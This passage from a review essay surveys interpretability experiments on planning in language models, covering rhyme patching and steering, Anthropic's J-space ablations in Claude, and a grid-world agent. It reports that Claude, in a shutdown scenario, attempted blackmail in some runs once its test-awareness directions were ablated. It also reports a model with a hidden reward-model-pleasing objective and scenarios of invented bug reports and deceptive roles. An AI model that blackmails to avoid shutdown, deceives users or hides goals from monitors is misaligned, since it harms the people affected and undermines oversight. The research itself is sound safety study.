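Ma and Rui also checked whether any large disturbance could have the same effect. They replaced the rhyme word's hidden state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements rarely if ever produced the new rhyme, whereas the real patch produced it 96 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90 percent in Qwen3-32B on the pair "fright" and "fear". They ran these controls only at the rhyme word, although their main finding concerns the line break. This hardly weakens the finding, because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce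 one particular rhyme 63 percent of the time.

The scoring of these controls is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to remove a plan. Ma and Rui ablated a state by replacing it with zeros, but they counted only how often the new rhyme appeared. Their figures don't show whether the ablated model still rhymed with "fright".

### Five heads that copy the rhyme

Only attention can carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. To find the attention heads responsible in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one head at a time at the line break, in layers 27 to 45. No single head had a measurable effect.

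They then ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word. Three heads gave the rhyme word 95 to 99 percent of their attention, but patching these three together still had almost no effect. Patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of completions.

A stricter test, called two-stage path patching, isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break. The researchers first run the original prompt with only the rhyme word's hidden state replaced, and record what each head writes at the line break. They then rerun the original prompt and insert only those recorded outputs. With the same five heads, this produced the new rhyme in 57 percent of completions. Replacing the whole hidden state produced it in 63 percent, so patching the five heads achieved about 90 percent of that rate. Neither random sets of heads nor MLPs had any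 effect. The rate fell to 47 percent with ten heads and 32 percent with fifteen. All these figures come from the same five prompt pairs, so the share carried by the five heads is uncertain.

A simple vote can show why three heads might do nothing while five do a lot. Suppose each of the five heads adds 1 point to the score of the old rhyme, and other sources add 3 points, for a total of 8. (These numbers are invented.) Patching a head moves its point to the new rhyme:

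| Edit | Old rhyme | New rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Patch one head | 7 | 1 |
| Patch three heads | 5 | 3 |
| Patch five heads | 3 | 5 |
| Delete five heads | 3 | 0 |

Testing the heads one at a time would miss all of them. Deleting all five together can also hide their effect, as the last row shows. Patching them changes the rhyme, but deleting them leaves the old rhyme most likely, because nothing competes with its other sources. Ma and Rui's result shows that the five heads are enough to change the rhyme, but not that the model would stop rhyming without them.

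### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, most of them both with and without instruction tuning. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing", with 105 first lines for each group. For each pair of rhymes, they computed a steering vector from 85 lines per rhyme. They then multiplied the vector by 1.5 and added it at one token while the model completed lines they had not used to compute it.

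For each model and pair of rhymes, the researchers tested every layer at two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break, and kept the combination that worked best. In most models, the steered lines then ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. Picking the best of many combinations inflates the results somewhat, but it can hardly explain an effect this large.

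They also used a "regeneration test" to look for backward planning, where the model chooses earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. For example, the second line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" was written to rhyme with "brick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then let the model complete the line. If the model had planned backward, the remaining words should still make an "-ick" word more likely, even though the model no longer sees anything to rhyme with. In all 23 models, the original rhyme came back more often than the other rhymes did by chance. In steered lines, the new rhyme came back about as often as the original rhyme did in unsteered lines.

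From this and similar results for question answering, Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" in models with 1 billion or more parameters. But their results on which positions steering works at closely match Ma and Rui's. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, and Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which they found an effect at the line break. When they repeated their experiment with steering vectors instead of patches, they again found this effect in Gemma 3 27B but not in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

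The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what to call a plan. Maar and colleagues count any earlier representation as a plan if it encodes some property of the later word and affects that word. A representation of "fright" qualifies because it encodes the sound "-ight". Ma and Rui say that most models merely condition on the rhyme word. But their definition, read literally, also makes the rhyme word a causally active planning site, since replacing its hidden state changes the rhyme.

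### Does the rhyme word hold a plan?

A simple program could write couplets without planning. It would write the second line word by word up to the last word, then look up the last word of the first line and pick a rhyme. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in its memory would change its rhyme every time. We would therefore expect an edit at the rhyme word to succeed with or without a plan.

The layers where these edits work also suggest that the edits in effect change the model's input. Ma and Rui show one successful patch at the rhyme word for each of their five pairs. Four of these patches are at layers 0, 1 or 2, where the model has barely processed the word, so patching there is nearly the same as changing the prompt.

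The regeneration test is better evidence because the simple program, whose words before the rhyme don't depend on the rhyme, would fail it. But a model might pass the test for other reasons. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the second may be about stars and may well end in "light" or "bright" even if nobody asked for a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because it changes the rhyme while keeping the first line the same. It may not remove the problem, because a vector averaged over many lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" probably carries some of their shared meaning as well as their sound. When Maar and colleagues steered a line about a bird's wing towards "-ight", the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

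The test also removes only the last word, so a model could pass it by planning just one or two words before the end. Evidence from Gemma 2 9B points to such late planning in many cases. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only towards the end of the second line. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied also retrieved the rhyme sound late.

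Those two heads provide good evidence that the rhyme can affect earlier words. After "And stood for years, enduring", the unedited model preferred "every trick", while the model steered towards "-ain" preferred "sun and rain". When the researchers removed the steering and patched in only the outputs these two heads had under it, the preference changed almost as much. In four such examples, this patching reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the steering effect. Four examples are too few to show how often this happens, and they were chosen from cases where steering strongly changed the model's predictions. Some of the unedited lines suggest that the model often does little to prepare its rhyme. To rhyme with "brick", Gemma 2 9B also wrote "strong against the trick" and "a testament to stick".

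A plan for a particular word, like Haiku's plan for "rabbit", seems to be rarer still. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models at the line break from "night" to "light" and back, which changes the word but keeps the rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models.

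The universal finding from Maar and colleagues is therefore fairly modest. All the models carry the sound of the first line forward, and it seems to influence at least some words before the rhyme. Editing the rhyme word's hidden state changes the information that any plan would be based on, but it doesn't remove a plan the model has already made or affect its ability to make one.

### Steering just before the rhyme

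Jacopin reported that six methods of editing hidden states failed to change rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, but steering with transcoder features succeeded. This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who changed rhymes with ordinary steering vectors. To check that his steering vectors could work, Jacopin used the same method to make a model say "Berlin" instead of "Paris". The probability of success was 39.3 percent, compared with less than 0.5 percent for each of 20 rhyme groups. He concluded that facts lie along directions in the hidden state, while planning takes a form that only transcoders reveal.

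The details of the six methods don't support such a sharp contrast. Four of them also injected transcoder features, and differed from the successful method mainly in how Jacopin chose the features. For example, he took the most active features, which turned out to represent themes such as nature and the outdoors. The other two methods, a steering vector and activation patching, didn't use transcoder features. All six methods also left the original rhyme in place, and Jacopin counted a success only when the target word became the model's first choice.

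The successful method differed on all these points. Jacopin searched the transcoder for features that promote rhyming words, suppressed those for the original rhyme, injected one for a new word, and measured that word's probability. In a poem whose third line ended in "about", this raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. Because Jacopin changed the choice of features, the edit and the score together, the comparison can't show that hidden-state methods are unable to find a plan.

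The position of the edit matters even more. Jacopin's prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", which is the whole last line except for its final word. The edit worked only at the last token of the prompt. The next word there is the rhyme, so raising the score of "around" doesn't require a plan.

Jacopin's first version described this token as the planning site and the result as a replication of the Haiku experiment. In July 2026 he published a correction saying that the edit works at the last token of the prompt, whereas in Haiku it worked at the line break. Further experiments had shown that the same edit at the line break doesn't change the rhyme in these models. He also withdrew a finding that rhyme features were active at the last token. His software had read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in the layer, and with the correct input the features were inactive. "Suppressing"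 them had therefore added a vector pointing away from the original rhyme, rather than removing anything.

*Planning or Improvisation?*, his follow-up from September 2026, reports those experiments in full. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last token, so we can learn little about rhyming from the location. But the rhyme feature had a much larger effect. In Gemma 2 2B, no random feature raised the probability of the word it promotes most above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme feature.

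Jacopin then cut the poem off at the last line break, so that the model had a whole line to write, and applied the edit there. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The edit changed the next word but not the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

After the edit, the number of lines ending in an "-ound" word rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines only repeated the injected word, "around", or opened with it and then reused its sound. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number fell from 17 to 0. Steering experiments that score the final word need to exclude lines where the edit itself inserted the target word.

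To rule out a plan that the transcoder could not represent, Jacopin also patched the entire line-break state, at every layer, between poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it. The original rhyme appeared in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without it. The two line-break states were measurably different, so they contained information about the preceding word, but Gemma 2 2B did not use it for the rhyme. This matches Ma and Rui's results for the smaller Gemma-3 models and Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2 2B improvised its rhyme for the line about the carrot.

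These details explain why Jacopin's steering vectors failed where those of Maar and colleagues worked. Maar and colleagues edited the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, and accepted any word with the right rhyme. Jacopin edited the token just before the rhyme and required one particular word.

Jacopin has also tried to replicate their steering in three models. In Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the share of rhyming lines from 60 to 30 percent, but in Gemma 2 2B a weaker version raised it by 20 points. He describes this as their exact protocol, but he steered at the last token of the prompt, at a fixed depth of about 80 percent of the layers. Maar and colleagues had searched for the best layer and position in each model, and in Llama models the best position was the rhyme word rather than the line break. His result shows that steering at a fixed place can have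 opposite effects in different models, but it provides little evidence about whether steering works at the best place.

Size alone doesn't explain why some models use the line break and others don't. Gemma 2 9B responds to steering there, but Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, does not. Jacopin suggests that the ability may appear somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Haiku, but differences in architecture or training must matter too. Ma and Rui don't establish which differences matter.

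### Choosing where to ablate

Probes can read the rhyme from Llama-3.1-70B's hidden state at the line break, but erasing it there would very probably not stop the model from rhyming, because the model takes the rhyme from the last word of the line before the break. Patching a position before ablating it would show whether the model uses the rhyme information there.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching identifies the line break, but removing the information there doesn't stop the model from rhyming. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break, so that later tokens could not get information from it, and the model still rhymed and prepared its rhymes well. The same was true when they blocked only the rhyme word, but rhyming broke down when they blocked both. Scores on the regeneration test were highest with neither blocked, which suggests that the model normally uses both tokens.

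These results are compatible with Ma and Rui's, although patching the line break of the same model changed the rhyme in 63 percent of completions. Patching makes the line break supply a wrong rhyme that can outweigh the right one, whereas blocking it leaves nothing to compete with the rhyme word. The rhyme word may also gain influence, because each head's attention weights add up to one and the blocked token's share goes to other tokens. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B attend to both the rhyme word and the line break. If Gemma-3-27B has similar heads, blocking either token would make them attend more to the other.

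The plan for an answer to a question may be spread out even more. When Maar and colleagues took questions that strongly suggested one noun and steered the model towards another, the new noun appeared much less often than in answers to questions written for it. They think the planned answer is probably distributed over several positions and layers, so an edit at one of them changes only part of it.

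Ablating whole layers is a cruder way to reach every copy at once. In his first study, Jacopin reports that Gemma 2 2B produced no rhymes in 10 couplets when he skipped layers 22 to 25. He concluded that the model needs these layers to commit to a rhyme, but the unedited model had rhymed in only 2 of 10 couplets, so the difference could easily be chance. Skipping only layers 24 and 25 raised the number of rhyming couplets to 8.

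He also argues that a model's rhyme can't be changed once it has been selected, since injecting "back" in layers 23 to 25 failed to displace "around". But the edit that promoted "around" was still running in those layers, so the test doesn't show how hard it is to displace a rhyme the model selected without an edit.

Blocking both tokens in Gemma-3-27B comes closest to preventing a rhyme plan, because it cuts off both known sources of the rhyme. It also hides all other information in those tokens, and Maar and colleagues did not report how well the model handled other tasks with both blocked. The model keeps its ability to plan. Because the first line is still in the text, the model could retrieve the rhyme again if the researchers lifted the block before the second line was finished.

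## Ablating the J-space in Claude models

Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma-3-27B from rhyming by blocking attention to two tokens, which also blocked all other information from those tokens. A more selective edit would remove only the planned word from each hidden state that represents it. This requires a direction for every word a model might be planning, including words for which no transcoder has a feature.

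Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, derived such directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the directions to replace single concepts in Claude models and to remove many concepts at once. They worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

### One direction for each word

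Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a hidden state affects what the model will say, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities, in which each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and take the hidden state h at layer ℓ and token t.
2. Work out how a tiny change to h would change the final hidden state at token t and at every later token t′.
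3. Average these effects over all such pairs of tokens and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
4. Multiply the result by W_U, the matrix that turns a final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Steps 2 and 3 give one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token. The dot product of a hidden state with that direction estimates how strongly the state disposes the model to output the token. To read a state, researchers rank the vocabulary by softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), where "norm" is the model's layer normalisation.

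The averaging matters because the same state can have different effects in different contexts. A representation of "hot" might promote "cold" in a prompt that asks for the opposite of a word. Averaging across 1,000 texts should largely cancel out such special uses and leave the general tendency to say "hot". Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, and it measures an effect on the output rather than a correlation.

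The resulting word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, they often name concepts the model is using but has not written. In the last few layers, they mostly show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a small share of its information to many specialised systems.

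### What counts as the J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so the word directions together can express any state. Removing everything they can express would delete the whole state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few word directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with non-negative weights.

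Suppose a hidden state had two dimensions and the vocabulary three words, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7). Sums of these directions with non-negative weights can reach every point in the plane. If each sum may use only one word, the J-space shrinks to three rays from the origin. The closest point on them to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), which is the state's J-space component, and the remainder is (0, 1). This remainder lies along the second word's direction, so it would have been part of the J-space component if each sum could use two words. The split therefore depends on the limit, which Gurnee and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

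The limit of 25 is based on the finding that, at a typical token in the workspace layers, about 25 word directions explain more of the hidden state than random directions would. Together they account for less than a tenth of its variance. Most of a hidden state is therefore outside the J-space, and the question is whether plans and goals depend on the small part inside.

### Replacing one concept with another

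The most precise edit exchanges two words, s and t. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are their directions, and h the hidden state. Then

c = V⁺h, and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Here c holds the amount of each word in the state, V⁺ (the pseudoinverse) separates the two amounts even if the directions overlap, and σ swaps them. If a state has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited state has 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to both directions.

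Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token, the answer became "6".

The same edit works on a rhyme plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already listed "fight" when the second line began. With "fight" swapped for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap ran at every token, including the one just before the rhyme, so the new last word alone would be weak evidence of planning, as in Jacopin's experiments. The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence, because the model wrote "morning" before the rhyme and the word suits "light". The model still carried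 out a plan for a rhyme, as Haiku did when it switched from "rabbit" to "habit".

Swaps can also change the model's decisions. One prompt contained a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat its choice. At the end of the prompt, the lens listed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one, although both versions named both strategies. Exchanging these directions between the two versions reversed the choice each time. The plan was for an action rather than a particular word, but it concerned only the next token.

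The swap was tested on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. After the swap, the model's first choice was the answer implied by the new concept in 54 percent of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the concept. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

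Other concepts were harder to replace. In 192 trials, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in questions about its properties. The model's answer changed to match the new concept in 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was weakly present in the J-space, so a failed swap may mean the model represents the concept some other way.

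### Does the rest of the state carry the concept too?

A successful swap shows that the J-space can control an answer, but the other nine tenths of the hidden state might control it just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and the remainder. Then they swapped concepts in 90 two-step questions, using each part separately.

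| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the new concept |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

The last row tests why swapping the remainder had any effect. After an edit outside the J-space, later layers might infer the new concept and write it into the J-space, a process similar to self-repair. The clamp prevents this by resetting the relevant J-space coordinates to their values from the unedited run, at every token and layer. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so that part must have depended on changes inside the J-space. The contrast was starker when models named a sport or animal they had been asked to think of. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for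 swapping the remainder and none for swapping the remainder with the clamp.

The clamp keeps the new concept out of the J-space, but it also holds the original concept there at its normal strength, where it competes with the edit. The 6 percent result shows that the answer follows the J-space when the J-space and the remainder disagree. It is weaker evidence about whether the remainder could support an answer if the J-space contained neither concept. Patching a component and deleting it can give different results, so removing the J-space content altogether is a better test of that.

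### Removing the ten strongest words

For the broad ablation, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active word directions at every token and in every layer of a chosen range, and set the hidden state's projection onto each of them to zero. They left the directions for words among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens unchanged. Removing those could simply have stopped the model from producing its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation differ in the range of layers edited.

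Heavy ablation reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to close to zero. It changed next-word predictions in ordinary text much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model's continuations were still plausible, but more generic.

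Fourteen tasks gave a wider picture of what the edit impaired in Sonnet 4.5:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near normal, even at heavy strength | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU); finding the odd one out; extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD); classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Scores well below those of an unedited Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions; open trivia questions (TriviaQA); analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher; translation; summaries; sonnets |
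| Much smaller loss with written steps than without | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), each solved both ways |

The edit removed ten directions where about 25 are typically active, so Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), goes too far in describing the experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely". The summary also goes too far in listing recall of simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. Performance fell on open trivia questions, which suggests that recall survived mainly when the model could choose from given options or complete a familiar sentence.

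The pattern fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, but task format may explain part of it. In all five tasks where performance held up, the model picks a label, an option or a passage from the text, whereas the tasks where performance collapsed require it to produce something the prompt doesn't contain. A damaged model could do better on the first kind merely because fewer outputs are possible.

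The mathematics problems are more informative because the questions were the same under both conditions. The model depended much less on the J-space when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could read intermediate results back from the text. This suggests that the ablation specifically removes silent reasoning. It also means that the edit would do little to prevent planning in a model that can write its plan down.

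Of the tasks in the set, sonnet writing comes closest to testing planning, because a sonnet needs rhymes prepared in advance. The ablated Sonnet 4.5 wrote worse sonnets than the much smaller Haiku 4.5. By the standard set out at the start, this suggests that the edit impaired planning, since performance held up on the other tasks. But sonnets also need metre and a developing theme, and the score doesn't measure rhyme separately. It also doesn't show whether the model formed fewer rhyme plans or formed them and failed to use them.

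Gurnee and colleagues compared the medium ablation with the removal of random directions. As in Jalal-Kamali's study, this is a weak control for projection. They used a stricter control, other edits of the same size, when they asked models to describe their own stream of consciousness. Removing the ten strongest words in the early workspace layers made the descriptions flatter and more mechanical, while the control edits left them close to normal. This effect was specific to the J-space, but the same comparison for sonnets and two-step questions would provide more evidence about planning.

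Even the heavy edit begins partway through the model's layers, so it leaves the keys and values in the lower layers intact. If the edit stopped midway through a text, the model could use those keys and values to rebuild J-space content.

### Keeping a concept active over many tokens

A lasting goal would have to influence the model while it writes about other things. Gurnee and colleagues tested a simple version of this by telling Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" first in several layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens listed "nine" and, in higher layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence as usual, and its text showed no sign of fruit or arithmetic.

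Instructions to keep a concept out of the J-space worked only partly. Without instructions, the concept almost never appeared in the lens. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task activated it somewhat, though far less than telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model "do not think about" the concept worked even less well, leaving it about as active as when the prompt merely mentioned it. For citrus fruits and similar categories, a mention alone was almost as effective as an instruction to concentrate. A prompt that forbids a goal by name may therefore put that goal into the J-space.

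The J-space stores little for long. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were present at any point across all workspace layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. Words from one category, such as animals, stayed active while the list remained in that category, but disappeared within a few words once it moved on to colours. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer doesn't need to keep a concept active, because attention can retrieve it from an earlier token. On this account, the lasting copy is in the cache, and the J-space contains what the model is currently using.

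An edit could target this retrieval instead of the content. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to identify the attention heads that copy J-space content most faithfully from one token to another, and switched off the top 1 percent of heads in the workspace layers. In the layers most affected, 67 percent of the 25 strongest words remained, compared with 86 percent after switching off equally many random heads. The most likely next word changed at only 5 percent of tokens, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. But the edit had a large effect on a task that requires carrying a concept forward, in which they injected a word's direction while the model read a question and later asked it which thought it had detected. The model named the right word in 54 percent of cases normally and in 9 percent without those heads.

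Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe another test of retention in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, argue that people need conscious access to link two events separated by a second or two, but not to link events that overlap. Lindsey proposed an equivalent test for Claude. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but not those with no gap.

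Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether an edit can stop a model from holding information over time, but Dehaene and colleagues give no figures. The word "violin" also remains in the text, where the model can attend to it however long the gap is. The ablation therefore more likely disrupted how the model retrieves or uses the word than erased its record of it.

### Edits that remove a restraint

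Removing a concept can make a model more likely to act on it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in the early workspace layers hardly affected the first task, but on the second the model named the forbidden country about five times as often. Suppressing another concept in the same category by the same amount had a clearly smaller effect. The model apparently needs an early representation of what it must avoid. Researchers who ablated a harmful concept only in those early layers might weaken the model's ability to avoid it.

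A blackmail test showed a similar risk with higher stakes. In this scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71 percent of runs, the unedited model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs.

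Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the directions for about 30 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at all tokens and in all workspace layers. The model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7 percent). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

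The 180 runs came from just six prompts, and the researchers compared the ablated model with the unedited one. Ablating an equal number of unrelated words would show whether any edit of this size can cause the occasional attempt. Still, the sharp fall in mentions of a test suggests that the edit removed what the researchers intended. This kind of edit can bring out behaviour that the model otherwise suppresses, which is a risk for anyone using it to prevent harmful goals. It is also useful to evaluators because it shows how a model might act if it believed the situation was real.

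### Dispositions learned in training

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku included a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model with the same hidden objective. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words in some workspace layers, even after unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens, an older method that treats a middle-layer state as if it were the final one, found neither word in the model with the objective.

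This is good evidence that a trained goal can leave a regular trace in the J-space, though the weights may produce that trace again for each reply. The researchers read the two words but did not remove them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour depended on them.

The researchers did test removal on a disposition they had trained using a method called counterfactual reflection training. The method is based on the idea that a model reasons with representations of things it might say. If so, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change how it acts even when nobody asks. They started Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?". Haiku could see excerpts from Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for Claude, when it wrote its answers.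 The researchers then deleted the excerpts and trained the model on its answers, without rewarding or penalising anything it did in the tasks.

The researchers tested the trained model on two sets of scenarios without asking it to reflect. In the first, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to summarise its progress. In the second, the model had a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. The scores run from 0 for honesty to 1 for clear deception. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space on these prompts. They ablated 176 such words for the first set and 63 for the second.

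| Scenarios | Original model | Trained model | Original model, ablated | Trained model, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the invented bugs, the ablation cut the trained model's advantage over the original from 0.18 to 0.03 without changing the original model's score. For the deceptive roles, it made both models less honest but cut the advantage only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of what training had added must have worked through other words or outside the J-space. The researchers chose the words separately for each set, from those that had risen most on its own prompts, so the edit might do less in situations for which they had not tuned it.

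The first result shows that editing the J-space can suppress much of a learned disposition while the edit is active, although the disposition stays in the weights. In this case the edit suppressed honesty, and the method does not selectively target bad dispositions.

### Behaviour that bypasses the J-space

Some computations don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been equally visible in the lens during all these tasks, so seeing a word there doesn't show that the current behaviour depends on it.

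In other cases the information is missing from the lens even though the model is using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the J-space. The counts did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and swapping them changed the answer. Mental arithmetic can also be partly hidden. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the intermediate result 21 for 63 made the model's first choice 133, the correct answer with 63, but swapping the 4 or the 17 changed almost nothing, so the first addition seems to have happened outside the J-space.

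Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space matters most when the model must pass a result to whatever operation the prompt requires. Routine operations can run without it, and no one can yet predict which tasks will need it. They warn that a misaligned behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space. An edit could then remove all sign of a goal from the lens but leave the behaviour intact.

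In their response to the paper, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that the J-space has broad influence. But they consider it unproven that it coordinates the rest of the model as the original theory describes. In that theory, the workspace sends its contents to every specialised module. A language model may instead consist of many loosely connected circuits, some of which the J-space never affects. If so, even a perfect ablation of the J-space might leave other routes by which a plan could affect the output.

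### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has directions only for single tokens, but many concepts span several. "Blackmail" appears in it as "black", so a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, and swapping the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change its answer.

The researchers could change "Russian" to "German" in the model's hidden states with an alternative method called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages leading up to the word, and the researchers averaged the hidden states at the point where the word was due. After some statistical correction, they used the average as a direction for the whole word. The vocabulary has to be chosen in advance, and the method sometimes picks up the final answer instead of the intermediate step. It makes longer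 words editable, but the edits could still miss a goal that takes a sentence to describe.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "User", "secret" and "tell" could belong to a plan to reveal a secret or to keep one. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space contents have some structure that the lens cannot detect. Researchers who removed all three words might disrupt both plans, and would find it hard to block only one.

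### Checks outside Anthropic

The published ablations all used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat them directly. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers a version for open models. Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

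A replication on one open model would not settle how far the results extend. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large, fully trained models and don't know how the J-space changes with size. In Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models they tested, the ablation they used for descriptions of experience made the text incoherent before it changed the tone. Generalizing from one model is also risky because Ma and Rui found, in experiments on couplets, that even large open models differ in where they store a rhyme.

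## Patching the goal and route of an agent in a grid world

Most of the plans in the experiments so far concern a single word, such as a rhyme, a noun or the answer to a question. An agent that has to get somewhere needs a goal that stays the same while it moves and a route of several steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for both in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it navigated small mazes. They could read rough traces of both from its hidden states, but patching those states one layer at a time never changed the model's next move.

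### The task

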